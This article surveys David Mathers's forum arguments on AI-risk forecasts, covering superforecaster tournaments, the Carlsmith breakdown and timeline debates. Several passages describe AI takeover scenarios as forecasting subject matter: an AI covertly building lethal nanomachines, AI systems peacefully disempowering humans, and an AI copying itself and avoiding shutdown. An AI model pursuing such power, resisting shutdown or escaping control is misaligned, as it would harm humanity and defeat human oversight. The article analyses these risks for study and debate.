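# David Mathers's arguments against high probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI

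## Who is David Mathers, and which estimates does he dispute?

David Mathers is a forecaster with a doctorate in philosophy who writes about artificial intelligence on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. He thinks that people in the movement tend to expect human-level AI too soon and to overestimate the chance that it takes over. He also thinks they have good reason to spend money on reducing the danger, so in his comments he disagrees both with people who dismiss the risk and with people who consider it overwhelming.

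On his forum profile, Mathers describes himself as a superforecaster and former philosophy PhD who is trying to get into AI governance. He also says he has been a member of Giving What We Can, whose members promise a share of their income to effective charities, since 2012. A superforecaster is someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project. In Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, Murray recalls earning the title by finishing in the top 2% of a season.

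Mathers took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and debated them. He mentioned this in March 2024, in the discussion under Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, where he also granted that superforecasters earn that title by forecasting questions quite unlike the fate of humanity by 2100. By November 2025 he was working at the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

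Mathers does not seem to have written up his case in one place. His forum posts cover related topics: a 2023 round-up of reasons to doubt that transformative AI or explosive economic growth is near, a warning about popular talk of AI "sentience", and a 2025 question asking whether anyone has a convincing answer to the philosopher David Thorstad's criticisms of longtermism. He makes the argument itself in comments under other people's posts. Most of them reply to someone who, in his view, had claimed too much, so he usually says how much he disagrees with that person's position and seldom argues for his own from scratch.

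### The estimates in dispute

People in this debate express their views as credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities. The most discussed credence is nicknamed P(doom). It is a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

A good sample of high estimates comes from February 2026. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. The lowest was 5% and the highest 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

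These are not quite P(doom) figures. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, so a respondent's figure for AI alone could be lower than the published one. The meaning of "disempowerment" is also unclear. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on events. Most people who go to such a summit have also already decided that the risk is worth devoting their careers to, so the survey is a poor guide to what experts in general believe, though a much better one to the opinions Mathers is addressing.

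One very low estimate comes from Rosenberg and colleagues, who brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, so the two figures show a range of opinion but are little guide to how many people hold either view. Mathers was not among the participants.

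That study used a much stricter definition than the summit did. Apart from extinction, an outcome counted as a catastrophe only if world output fell below $1 trillion a year, or the population fell below one million, and stayed there for at least a million years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this definition would cover only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from an AI takeover. In the cases he considers typical, the economy booms under AI control, and some humans survive with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and no say over the rest.

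The definition explains only part of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. That is a ratio of 32 to one, compared with more than 160 to one on the other question. Neither question covers a loss of control in which nobody is killed, which is a good part of what concerns Greenblatt.

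### What Mathers holds, and the numbers he has given

Mathers stated his view most plainly in December 2025. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, had called on the movement to rethink its belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Mathers partly agreed. He wrote that people in EA had, on average, "overrated the imminence of AGI and the risk of takeover", though he called this a matter of degree. He still thought it at least reasonable to believe that work on AI safety and governance has very high expected value (the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability).

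In that sentence Mathers objects to two things, the dates and the likelihood of takeover, and he has put numbers only on the first. Those numbers come from an exchange a month earlier in the comments on Bouchard (2025), *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay that put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Mathers replied by citing a survey by his employer. It described a "rapid scenario" for 2030 in which AI can compete with the best human minds and surpass them: no freelance programmer outperforms it, autonomous researchers compress years of work into days or months, and robots can fix the plumbing in a stranger's house. By his account, the median expert and superforecaster gave this scenario a 23% chance.

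Mathers had answered the survey himself. He could not remember his figure but thought it was "maybe 2-3%", with the chances "getting rather higher by 2040". He thought, but was not certain, that the question was about what AI would be capable of, whether or not anyone had deployed it. Later in the exchange he said his median for "real AGI" was probably 25 years away, or around 2050. That is about seventeen years later than the median respondent at the 2026 summit, who expected even odds of AGI by 2033. The summit's organisers had defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including manual jobs. Mathers did not define "real AGI", but he doubted that even the rapid scenario would qualify if machines still could not replace manual labour, so the two thresholds are probably similar. Both of his figures are now more than a year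 old, which is a long time in this field.

Those numbers made him the optimist about AI progress in that conversation. Bouchard gave the rapid scenario less than one chance in 10,000, and Mathers found such certainty "pretty incomprehensible to me even as a considerable skeptic". He had been influenced partly by his own experience with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When he asked it about an idea he had once meant to turn into a philosophy paper, its reply included a clever objection that he had not thought of and was fairly sure nobody had published.

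He also told Bouchard to give weight to the panel's 23%, which is a little awkward because his own answer was roughly a tenth as high. But he was objecting to a gap of several orders of magnitude, and he added that the epistemology of disagreement is complicated and that it may sometimes be all right to keep one's view against expert consensus.

Mathers does not appear to have published his own estimate of the risk of catastrophe, though the small percentages throughout his comments could be mistaken for one. In the 2024 discussion, he mentions a risk of "2-3%" when imagining what a superforecaster might say after a change of mind. He also uses the figure of one in a thousand, which is both the sceptics' rough estimate and a threshold from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill.

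His dates do settle one thing about the shape of the disagreement. Leaving aside disasters that need no AGI, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is the product of two others:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by then)

Someone whose median for AGI is about 2050 must give it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. If a person who is certain of AGI this century puts the total risk at 25%, replacing that certainty with 50%, the lowest value Mathers's median allows, reduces the total to 12.5%. Later dates alone can therefore at most halve the estimate, though they could also lower the risk once AGI exists by giving people longer to prepare. Still, anyone who shares his dates and wants a figure far below the summit's has to get most of the reduction from doubts about what happens once AGI exists. This is consistent with the summit's own answers,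 in which respondents who expected AGI later tended to give lower risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

### Where he thinks the high estimates came from

Bouchard blamed much of the movement's confidence about AGI on LessWrong, the website at the centre of the rationalist community, where many of the arguments for high AI risk took shape. Mathers thought this overstated the site's influence. He sees roughly two groups among the people in EA who care about AI. Some believe strongly in a particular set of LessWrong ideas about how near AGI is. Others reason that "we should take positive EV bets with a small chance of paying off" ("EV" is expected value), and work on AI in case AGI arrives soon. He pointed out that much of the academic work from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute defended such bets and passed peer review at philosophy journals that reject around 90% of submissions.

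A person who makes the bet doesn't need a high P(doom), and could accept every criticism Mathers makes of the estimates without changing jobs. The same criticisms would weaken a person's reason for working on AI much more if that reason is that AGI is nearly here.

Mathers traces the movement's interest in AI mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who knew MacAskill and Toby Ord when they were founding EA and whose Future of Humanity Institute was down the corridor from them. Mathers, who was in Oxford at the time and on the edge of the movement, remembers people there discussing extinction risk from AI as a serious contender for the best cause by 2014 at the latest. He doubts that they got the idea from LessWrong, although they were talking to people from the site.

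Mathers cites MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* as an example of the more cautious Oxford tone. In 2022 the book still allowed that AGI might be more than fifty years away, and it quoted an estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Mathers says many LessWrong writers regard twenty years as a long wait. He also takes the book as evidence that people were ready to bet heavily on AI risk well before belief in imminent AGI became popular.

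The book is good evidence of the tone, but it can't show who got the idea from whom. For that, Mathers relies mainly on his memory. He acknowledges that Bostrom had long been in contact with Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, and that it is hard to know which of them influenced the other. Another commenter, Denkenberger, came to the subject through Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* instead. The cautious tone had faded by 2026, at least among the leaders at the summit, 73% of whom thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2035.

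A commenter who posts as Linch objected that it was the wrong question to ask who knew whom in Oxford. Linch wrote that people in EA think AGI is reasonably likely mainly because the best available evidence supports it. As a comparison, Linch said that one can explain Google's reliance on advertising by recounting which advertising company it bought, but the economics of internet search would have pushed Google towards advertising anyway.

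Mathers called this a fair objection. He conceded that explaining a belief by its social history presupposes that the believers are wrong, "or at least, merely luckily right". He still maintained that if a sociological explanation is appropriate at all, LessWrong's part in it is undoubtedly important but smaller than Bouchard thinks.

He may have conceded more than he needed to. Bouchard replied to Linch that the two kinds of explanation do not compete. A woman may believe in evolution because she learned about it in biology class, and evolution is still true. How people came to their beliefs also affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If the 59 people at the summit had each arrived at their figure alone, a median of 25% would be stronger evidence than if most of them had absorbed it from the same few writers and friends. In the second case the figure could still be right, but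 fewer than 59 independent opinions would support it.

Linch's claim was weaker than the analogy with Google suggests. Linch claimed that by 2025 anyone with the movement's ambitions would have come to take AI seriously, even without Bostrom and LessWrong, and would have reached similar probabilities "within an order of magnitude or so". Since 25% and 2.5% are an order of magnitude apart, one could accept this claim and still think the summit's median is several times too high.

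## Why does he distrust high numbers that rest on long informal arguments?

Mathers objects mainly to the kind of reasoning behind high estimates. He explained why in March 2024, in the comments under Rosenberg and colleagues' forum summary of their study of worried and sceptical forecasters. According to the summary, the worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. The organisers called this a difference in worldview. Mathers thought it was too early to say so, because the worried participants might trust long arguments only about AI and not on other subjects, which could mean they were making an exception for a favourite idea.

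Ted Sanders, one of the sceptics in the study, had a more charitable explanation. Nobody has ever built AGI, or a technology that kills everyone, so a sceptic can just point to the historical record. Anyone who expects a break with that record has to say why, and the answer will naturally have several steps. Mathers thought this was probably right, but that it didn't help the worried side's case. "This is not a sporting contest," he wrote. Defending a difficult position well earns no extra marks, and people who want to believe true things should mostly avoid positions that are hard to argue for.

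Over several replies his argument comes to roughly this:

1. High credences in an AI catastrophe rest on an informal argument with many steps.
2. Long, complicated arguments about how the future will go are usually wrong.
3. Careful people with no particular reason to be biased spent many hours on this argument and came away with a very different view of its strength.
4. A good enough argument would probably have moved them.
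5. So the argument is probably too weak to justify a high credence.

Mathers leaves the claim that a good argument would have moved these people unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

He also thinks people in AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds than superforecasters do. If people in AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, and stories about apocalypse and salvation have always given people a sense of meaning. A superforecaster would lose very little by deciding that the risk is a few percent after all.

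Alex Lawsen, another participant in the study, pointed out that superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several of the worried participants had records at least as good. Mathers granted the first point. He said he was claiming only that the superforecasters' reaction is a bad sign for credences that rest on the informal argument for catastrophe. He was not claiming that superforecasters are well calibrated on an AI catastrophe (that is, that their probabilities match how often such things happen), or that the risk is therefore about 1 in 1,000.

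Mathers makes an exception for arguments that depend on scientific or mathematical knowledge the audience lacks, and says he is open to being shown that AI is such a case. This exception could be large, because machine-learning researchers are better placed than others to judge whether a training method tends to produce dangerous goals, though they have no obvious advantage in judging whether governments would notice a dangerous system in time.

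### Two attempts at persuasion

Two studies provide evidence that outsiders remain unpersuaded. The earlier one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

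Readers had several complaints about this result. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that two months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Other participants described slow written exchanges with teammates they knew only by username.

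The 2023 study was partly a response to these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues say in the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, that they chose sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons for their estimates. For the other side, they looked for people they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

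The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, a standard statement of the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side in which they had to summarise each other's views. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31.

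| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who was correcting a typing error. The sceptics' mean estimate fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

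The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

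Part of the reason is that someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the sceptics disagreed because of some fact that everyone will know by the end of the decade.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement either. When asked for the other side's best arguments, both groups mostly listed the ones that side had given itself. One worried participant, under the alias Stella, described the sceptics' case almost exactly as Mathers does. She said that arguments for existential risk often run through many steps with no direct evidence, and that "these types of arguments are often wrong". She understood the objection, but it evidently didn't persuade her side.

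The sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade, which is a slight problem for Mathers. By the same test, nobody should put much trust in the case for 0.1%. He can accept this, since he doesn't defend that number, but anyone who quotes the study as proof that the risk is tiny has to explain why failing to persuade counts against only one side.

### Did the study choose its audience fairly?

Lawsen's main complaint was that Rosenberg and colleagues had picked the superforecasters because they were sceptical. Mathers had described them as clever people with no particular reason to be biased, and had said that an argument deserves real confidence when it persuades such people picked more or less at random. Lawsen didn't object to choosing sceptics for the study, but thought that failing to convince a random group and failing to convince a group chosen for disagreeing with you were "very different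 pieces of evidence".

Mathers conceded the point ("Ok, I slightly overstated") and then argued from the two studies together. He said that the selection of superforecasters in the XPT was fairly random, and that hearing the arguments did not change their views. The organisers then gave some of the more sceptical ones much more time and better opponents, and their views didn't change either. He thought the less sceptical ones would most likely have kept their views too. He added that no amount of exposure to the arguments would raise the median for superforecasters as a group much above 0.75%.

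This last claim goes well beyond the evidence. Nobody had yet presented the arguments well to a fair sample. The XPT's sample was reasonably fair but didn't hear the arguments properly, and the follow-up, which presented them well, used a skewed sample. The people the organisers didn't invite back are also the ones most likely to have changed their estimates, so inferring their reaction from that of the most sceptical is risky. Mathers replied that the two groups' initial estimates were not far apart, with medians of about 0.3% and 0.1%. This supports his claim a little, although the second figure covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

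Sanders, who was in the sceptical group as a domain expert rather than a superforecaster, partly agreed with Mathers. He thought "we still get some information" from so many hours of debate having changed so little. It is easy to imagine sceptics finding holes in their thinking and raising their low estimates by a few percentage points.

### How much should a failure to persuade count?

Some invented numbers show what is at stake between Lawsen and Sanders. Suppose you start out 50% sure that the argument for high risk is sound, meaning here that it is good enough to justify a high credence. Suppose also that a sound argument fails to persuade a careful audience 50% of the time, and an unsound one fails 90% of the time. The audience listens and is not persuaded. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the argument is sound is now

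(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 36%

Even sound arguments will usually fail to persuade an audience of known sceptics. If sound arguments fail 80% of the time and unsound ones 95%, a failure lowers the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to 0.40 / 0.875, or about 46%. Sanders is right that the result carries some information, and Lawsen is right that it carries much less.

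To see how this affects an estimate of the risk, suppose you would put the risk at 30% if the argument is sound and 2% if it isn't. These numbers are also illustrative, and none is Mathers's.

| Audience | Sound argument fails | Unsound argument fails | Chance the argument is sound | Your estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has listened | – | – | 50% | 16% |
| Careful and open-minded | 50% | 90% | 36% | 12% |
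| Chosen for scepticism | 80% | 95% | 46% | 15% |
| Nearly always moved by sound arguments | 10% | 90% | 10% | 5% |

Mathers called the superforecasters' reaction "an extremely strong signal". Starting from even odds, only something like the last row would justify that description, and that row applies only if sound arguments persuade careful people nearly every time. His own experience counts against this. He says philosophy is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince their authors and hardly anybody else, and that seeing so many of them taught him not to put much faith in argument. But philosophers argue on both sides of most questions, so some of those unpersuasive arguments must have true conclusions. If good arguments in philosophy often fail to persuade, a good argument about AI could also fail to persuade.

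Mathers also risks counting one consideration twice. He begins with a general presumption against long arguments about the future, then adds as a separate point that the superforecasters were not convinced. But some of them were unconvinced because they share the presumption. One, under the alias Gus, listed the weakness of risk assessments "based on thought experiments not evidence" among his side's best points. Someone who discounts every argument of this kind would discount a good one too, so their verdict is weak evidence about this one in particular.

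The sceptics had several objections to specific steps in the argument. For example, they doubted that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and they thought researchers would probably learn to control these systems.

### Do the high numbers need a long argument?

Mathers assumes that the worried side is the one relying on a long argument, which Lawsen also disputed. The worried group's list of its own best arguments began with the claim that *survival* requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. On that view, the optimists are the ones relying on a long chain of events. Lawsen noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left this point out, which is the clearest sign in the study that the sceptics may not have fully understood the other side. It's hard to know how much the worried group cared about the point, though, because the full report supports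 it only with a three-word quotation from one participant.

A high estimate could also start from a short argument. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, have often died out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. In a footnote to his longest comment, Mathers says that a similar simple thought, that a new class of agents more powerful than us could end up on top, moves him much more than anything more complicated. He compares it to an argument from the history of colonialism and empire, but considers the analogy quite weak because people get to design the new agents.

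His objection therefore applies most strongly to people who reach a high number by adding detailed claims about how AI systems will behave. Someone who gives 10% because of what happened to the mammoths may be making a poor comparison, but that is a separate objection and needs its own argument.

### What the sceptics were unpersuaded of

Greenblatt's objection to the study's definition of catastrophe matters here too. Several sceptics argued that killing everybody is very hard, but that doesn't count against one of his scenarios, in which AI systems win legal rights and come to own nearly everything through peaceful competition. One worried participant lowered their estimate during the project because they moved some probability from existential catastrophe, as the study defined it, to AI takeover.

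Josh Rosenberg replied that the organisers had first wanted a broader definition, closer to the one in Toby Ord's work, but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether humanity had lost its long-term potential. Their worried advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the problem.

Other answers in the study suggest that a broader definition would have left a large gap. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among worried participants and 2450 among sceptics. The question is imperfect, since a future in which people happily defer to AI advisers would also count, but a sceptic who expects no displacement of any kind for four centuries is unlikely to expect a hostile takeover this century.

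However, the sceptics accepted much of the worried group's picture. They gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88%. They also gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within the next thousand years, compared with the worried group's 40%. I would not put much weight on anybody's forecast for the year 3000, but at 30% the sceptics have not dismissed the danger, and they mostly reject the claim that it will arrive this century.

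### How superforecasters' predictions about AI have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have resolved since that exchange. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 of them. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

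The Institute gives the details in a companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

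Both groups erred in the opposite direction on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters expected slower change than experts did in both fields, so they were more accurate than the experts about hydrogen but less accurate about AI.

These misses somewhat weaken Mathers's argument, though they would do far more damage to a claim he never made, that superforecasters are well calibrated about AI. He trusts the superforecasters' reaction partly because of their predictive record, and their record on AI is now poor. The experts' better results are also some evidence for his own exception about technical knowledge. In terms of the invented numbers above, both are reasons to think that a sound argument about AI could easily have failed to persuade this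 audience.

The damage is limited, because the sceptics and the worried group already agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100. They disagreed about what it would do and how soon it would displace people, and a test score doesn't settle either question. The Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so the results don't show that the people with high estimates were better forecasters.

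Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, their median date was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. This fits what the sceptics told the organisers in 2023, that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would do more than theory to change their minds.

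Experts' estimates of a catastrophe are still well below the highest figures in the debate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and a 2% chance if progress is slow. Mathers said in 2024 that he would feel quite differently about the earlier study if the superforecasters had all moved to 1 or 2%. The experts' figures are at or above that level, but they come from a different group and concern a disaster that most of humanity could survive.

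## Which steps on the way to catastrophe does he consider uncertain?

Mathers has written mainly about two steps on the way to an AI catastrophe: the arrival of AGI, and the move from an AI system that would find power useful to one that actually pursues it. How far doubts about either step should lower an overall estimate of the risk depends on how the steps combine.

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known breakdown in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans with a good grasp of what power over people would allow. A short version makes three claims about the years up to 2070. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put his own numbers on them in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

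| Claim | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrival:** people can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| **Misalignment:** safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| **Takeover:** unsafe systems permanently disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% | 17 |

Each percentage is the probability of a claim given that the claims above it are true, so multiplying the percentages in a column gives the probability that all three are true. For Carlsmith, that is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 5%. He raised this estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

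Soares and Carlsmith disagree most about whether AI would take over, and very little about whether advanced AI will arrive. Soares thought a clever enough system could take over mainly by thinking. In his scenario, it could design nanomachines, hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work, and spread the machines through every human bloodstream before killing everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that such scenarios are harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking. He also doubted that dangerous abilities would appear suddenly, since the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and took years to improve.

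### Does splitting a claim into steps make it look too unlikely?

Soares suspected that even his 77% was too low, partly because of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who splits a claim into many stages and dislikes giving any of them more than 80% or 90% will end up with a low probability whatever the claim is. Ten stages at 80% each, for example, give 11%. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to an optimistic blogger who had used five stages, points out that even 90% at every stage gives only 59%.

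Estimates of the risk can be too low for other reasons. People may judge each step from today's perspective when they should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If companies have deployed powerful systems that nobody knows how to make safe, things are already going badly, and takeover is more likely than it seems today. A list of steps can also miss some of the routes to disaster. Carlsmith suggested that someone might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity, and Soares said that accidents were most of what he had in mind.

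Multiplying the probabilities is sound, though. If the answer is too low, either one of the inputs was too low or the list left out a route to catastrophe. The fallacy also explains little of this gap. It involves timidly lowering 99% to 90%, whereas Carlsmith gave takeover a probability of 20%, and anyone who wants to persuade him of a very different figure has to argue about takeover.

Mathers does not appear to have commented on this breakdown or given probabilities for its steps. His distrust of long arguments is a related but separate objection. His median date for AGI implies at least a 50% chance that it arrives by 2070, so if he strongly disagrees with Soares about the overall probability, they must disagree mostly about misalignment and takeover.

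### Will AGI arrive within ten years?

Whether artificial superintelligence will arrive matters much more to someone asking about the next decade, which was the subject of a long exchange in January 2026. It began with *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell 2026), in which the philosopher Richard Chappell argued that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that this is enough to make AI safety urgent.

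A commenter, the AI researcher fergusq, thought 1% was far too high. Fergusq argued that the chance for any given decade starts out well below 1%, and that recent progress does little to raise it because language models cannot work out which abilities they are missing and then learn them efficiently, as general intelligence requires. Fergusq also compared the present excitement to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. Engineers did not complete the first general-purpose electronic computer until 1945.

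Mathers took a position between the two. On 9 January he told Chappell that he thought the chance of AGI in the next decade was over 1%, but did not know how to prove it to a sceptic. He said AI had improved a great deal in a short time, and it didn't seem to him that more than twenty jumps of similar size remained before AGI, though he could not find enough evidence for that. On 23 January he told fergusq that he "strongly" agreed AGI probably would not arrive within ten years. Any figure from just over 1% to well under 50% would fit both statements.

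In between, on 22 January, he offered Bouchard a rough calculation to show how hard it is to get close to zero:

1. Suppose there is a 25% chance of AGI in the next hundred years.
2. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is 2.5% per decade.
3. Cut the next decade's share fivefold, because AGI may be much less likely so soon. That leaves 0.5%.

He thought 0.5% was still worth worrying about, given the stakes. He was starting from something he hoped a sceptic could accept, not giving his own forecast. He introduced the 25% with "if we say" and added that it might be "way too high", though it could also be too low. The 0.5% is also far below what his own median of about 2050 implies.

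A determined sceptic can reject the 25%, and nothing in the calculation rules that out. Spreading the probability evenly over the century is also doubtful, although correcting this would probably raise the result. As Chappell argued, superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when progress has already been surprising and a fair number of experts think it could be close than in a random decade. By that reasoning, the next ten years should get more than a tenth of the century's probability, so Mathers's fivefold cut is a large concession.

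Fergusq answered that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Mathers didn't think AGI within a century was extraordinary in the way a supernatural claim is, or even in the way Scotland winning the next football World Cup would be. He argued that people know general intelligence is physically possible, that aviation changed enormously between 1900 and 1960, and that companies were about to spend trillions of dollars on AI.

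### How much weight should experts and investors get?

Because Mathers found the technical evidence hard to evaluate, he relied heavily on what other people believe. He told fergusq that anyone can misjudge an argument, so a person who wants accurate credences should move some way towards the views of credible people who disagree, even after questioning them and finding their arguments weak.

Mathers named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, as experts who take near-term AGI seriously. He added that Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, whom people often quote as sceptics, give dates for it only ten or twenty years away. Bouchard objected that plenty of clever people believe in UFOs, and that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI. Mathers replied that supernatural beliefs conflict with a scientific picture of the world, while near-term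 AGI does not. He granted that outside textbook science it is hard to tell how much deference anyone deserves.

Mathers's experts are not a random sample of the field, and he guessed that even LeCun and Marcus expect AGI sooner than many machine-learning researchers do. In a 2025 survey that Bouchard cited, 76% of AI researchers called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Mathers had replied in December that people mean very different percentages by "unlikely". He did take the answers as evidence that researchers don't find the idea that scaling could produce AGI completely stupid, which is enough for a dispute about whether the chance is above 1%.

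He also gives some weight to what AI companies say, though he expects them to lie to some degree in their own interests and to overestimate their progress. His reasons are that they are at the front of the field, that they would lose their credibility if they promised far too much, and that they keep persuading outsiders to invest large sums.

Fergusq thought Mathers was badly underestimating the incentive to exaggerate. OpenAI could go bankrupt if it failed to deliver, so its leaders would say AGI was close whatever they believed, and Google and Microsoft had share prices to protect. Mathers replied that hype only works as a strategy if it fools people who are risking serious money. He was more confident that it's hard to raise a fortune for something that obviously won't work than he was in any technical argument about how far away AGI is.

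But fergusq had met some of these investors and reported that they didn't understand the technology. One acquaintance had been paid millions for a good-sounding idea with no product, clients or research behind it. Fergusq's other example was Lovable, a Swedish start-up valued at $6.6 billion for a coding tool built on another company's language model. When Mathers said he had thought economists considered markets mostly efficient, Bouchard explained that efficiency mainly means that an individual investor will struggle to beat the market, and that the market can still be wrong.

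The investment argument has another weakness, which Mathers himself had pointed out a month earlier. In a comment on Bouchard's essay about an AI bubble, he wrote that high valuations of technology companies don't require a 10% chance of AGI, because models that only made office workers much more productive would be worth a great deal. Bouchard agreed and said he had never seen analysts' reports treat AGI as a serious consideration. The investment is therefore good evidence that investors expect useful products, but only weak evidence that they expect AGI. In January Mathers accepted that investors might not take the talk of AGI seriously at all, and said he would feel very differently if the dispute were about a 10% or 50% chance.

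His use of experts is also in tension with his doubts about high estimates of the risk. He told fergusq that he was citing Hinton and Bengio on when AGI might arrive, not on how dangerous it would be. But both have warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and if their standing in the field gives weight to their views on timing, it should also give some weight to their views on the technical side of the danger.

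### What has 2026 done to his timeline?

Most of the evidence since January counts against his view. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

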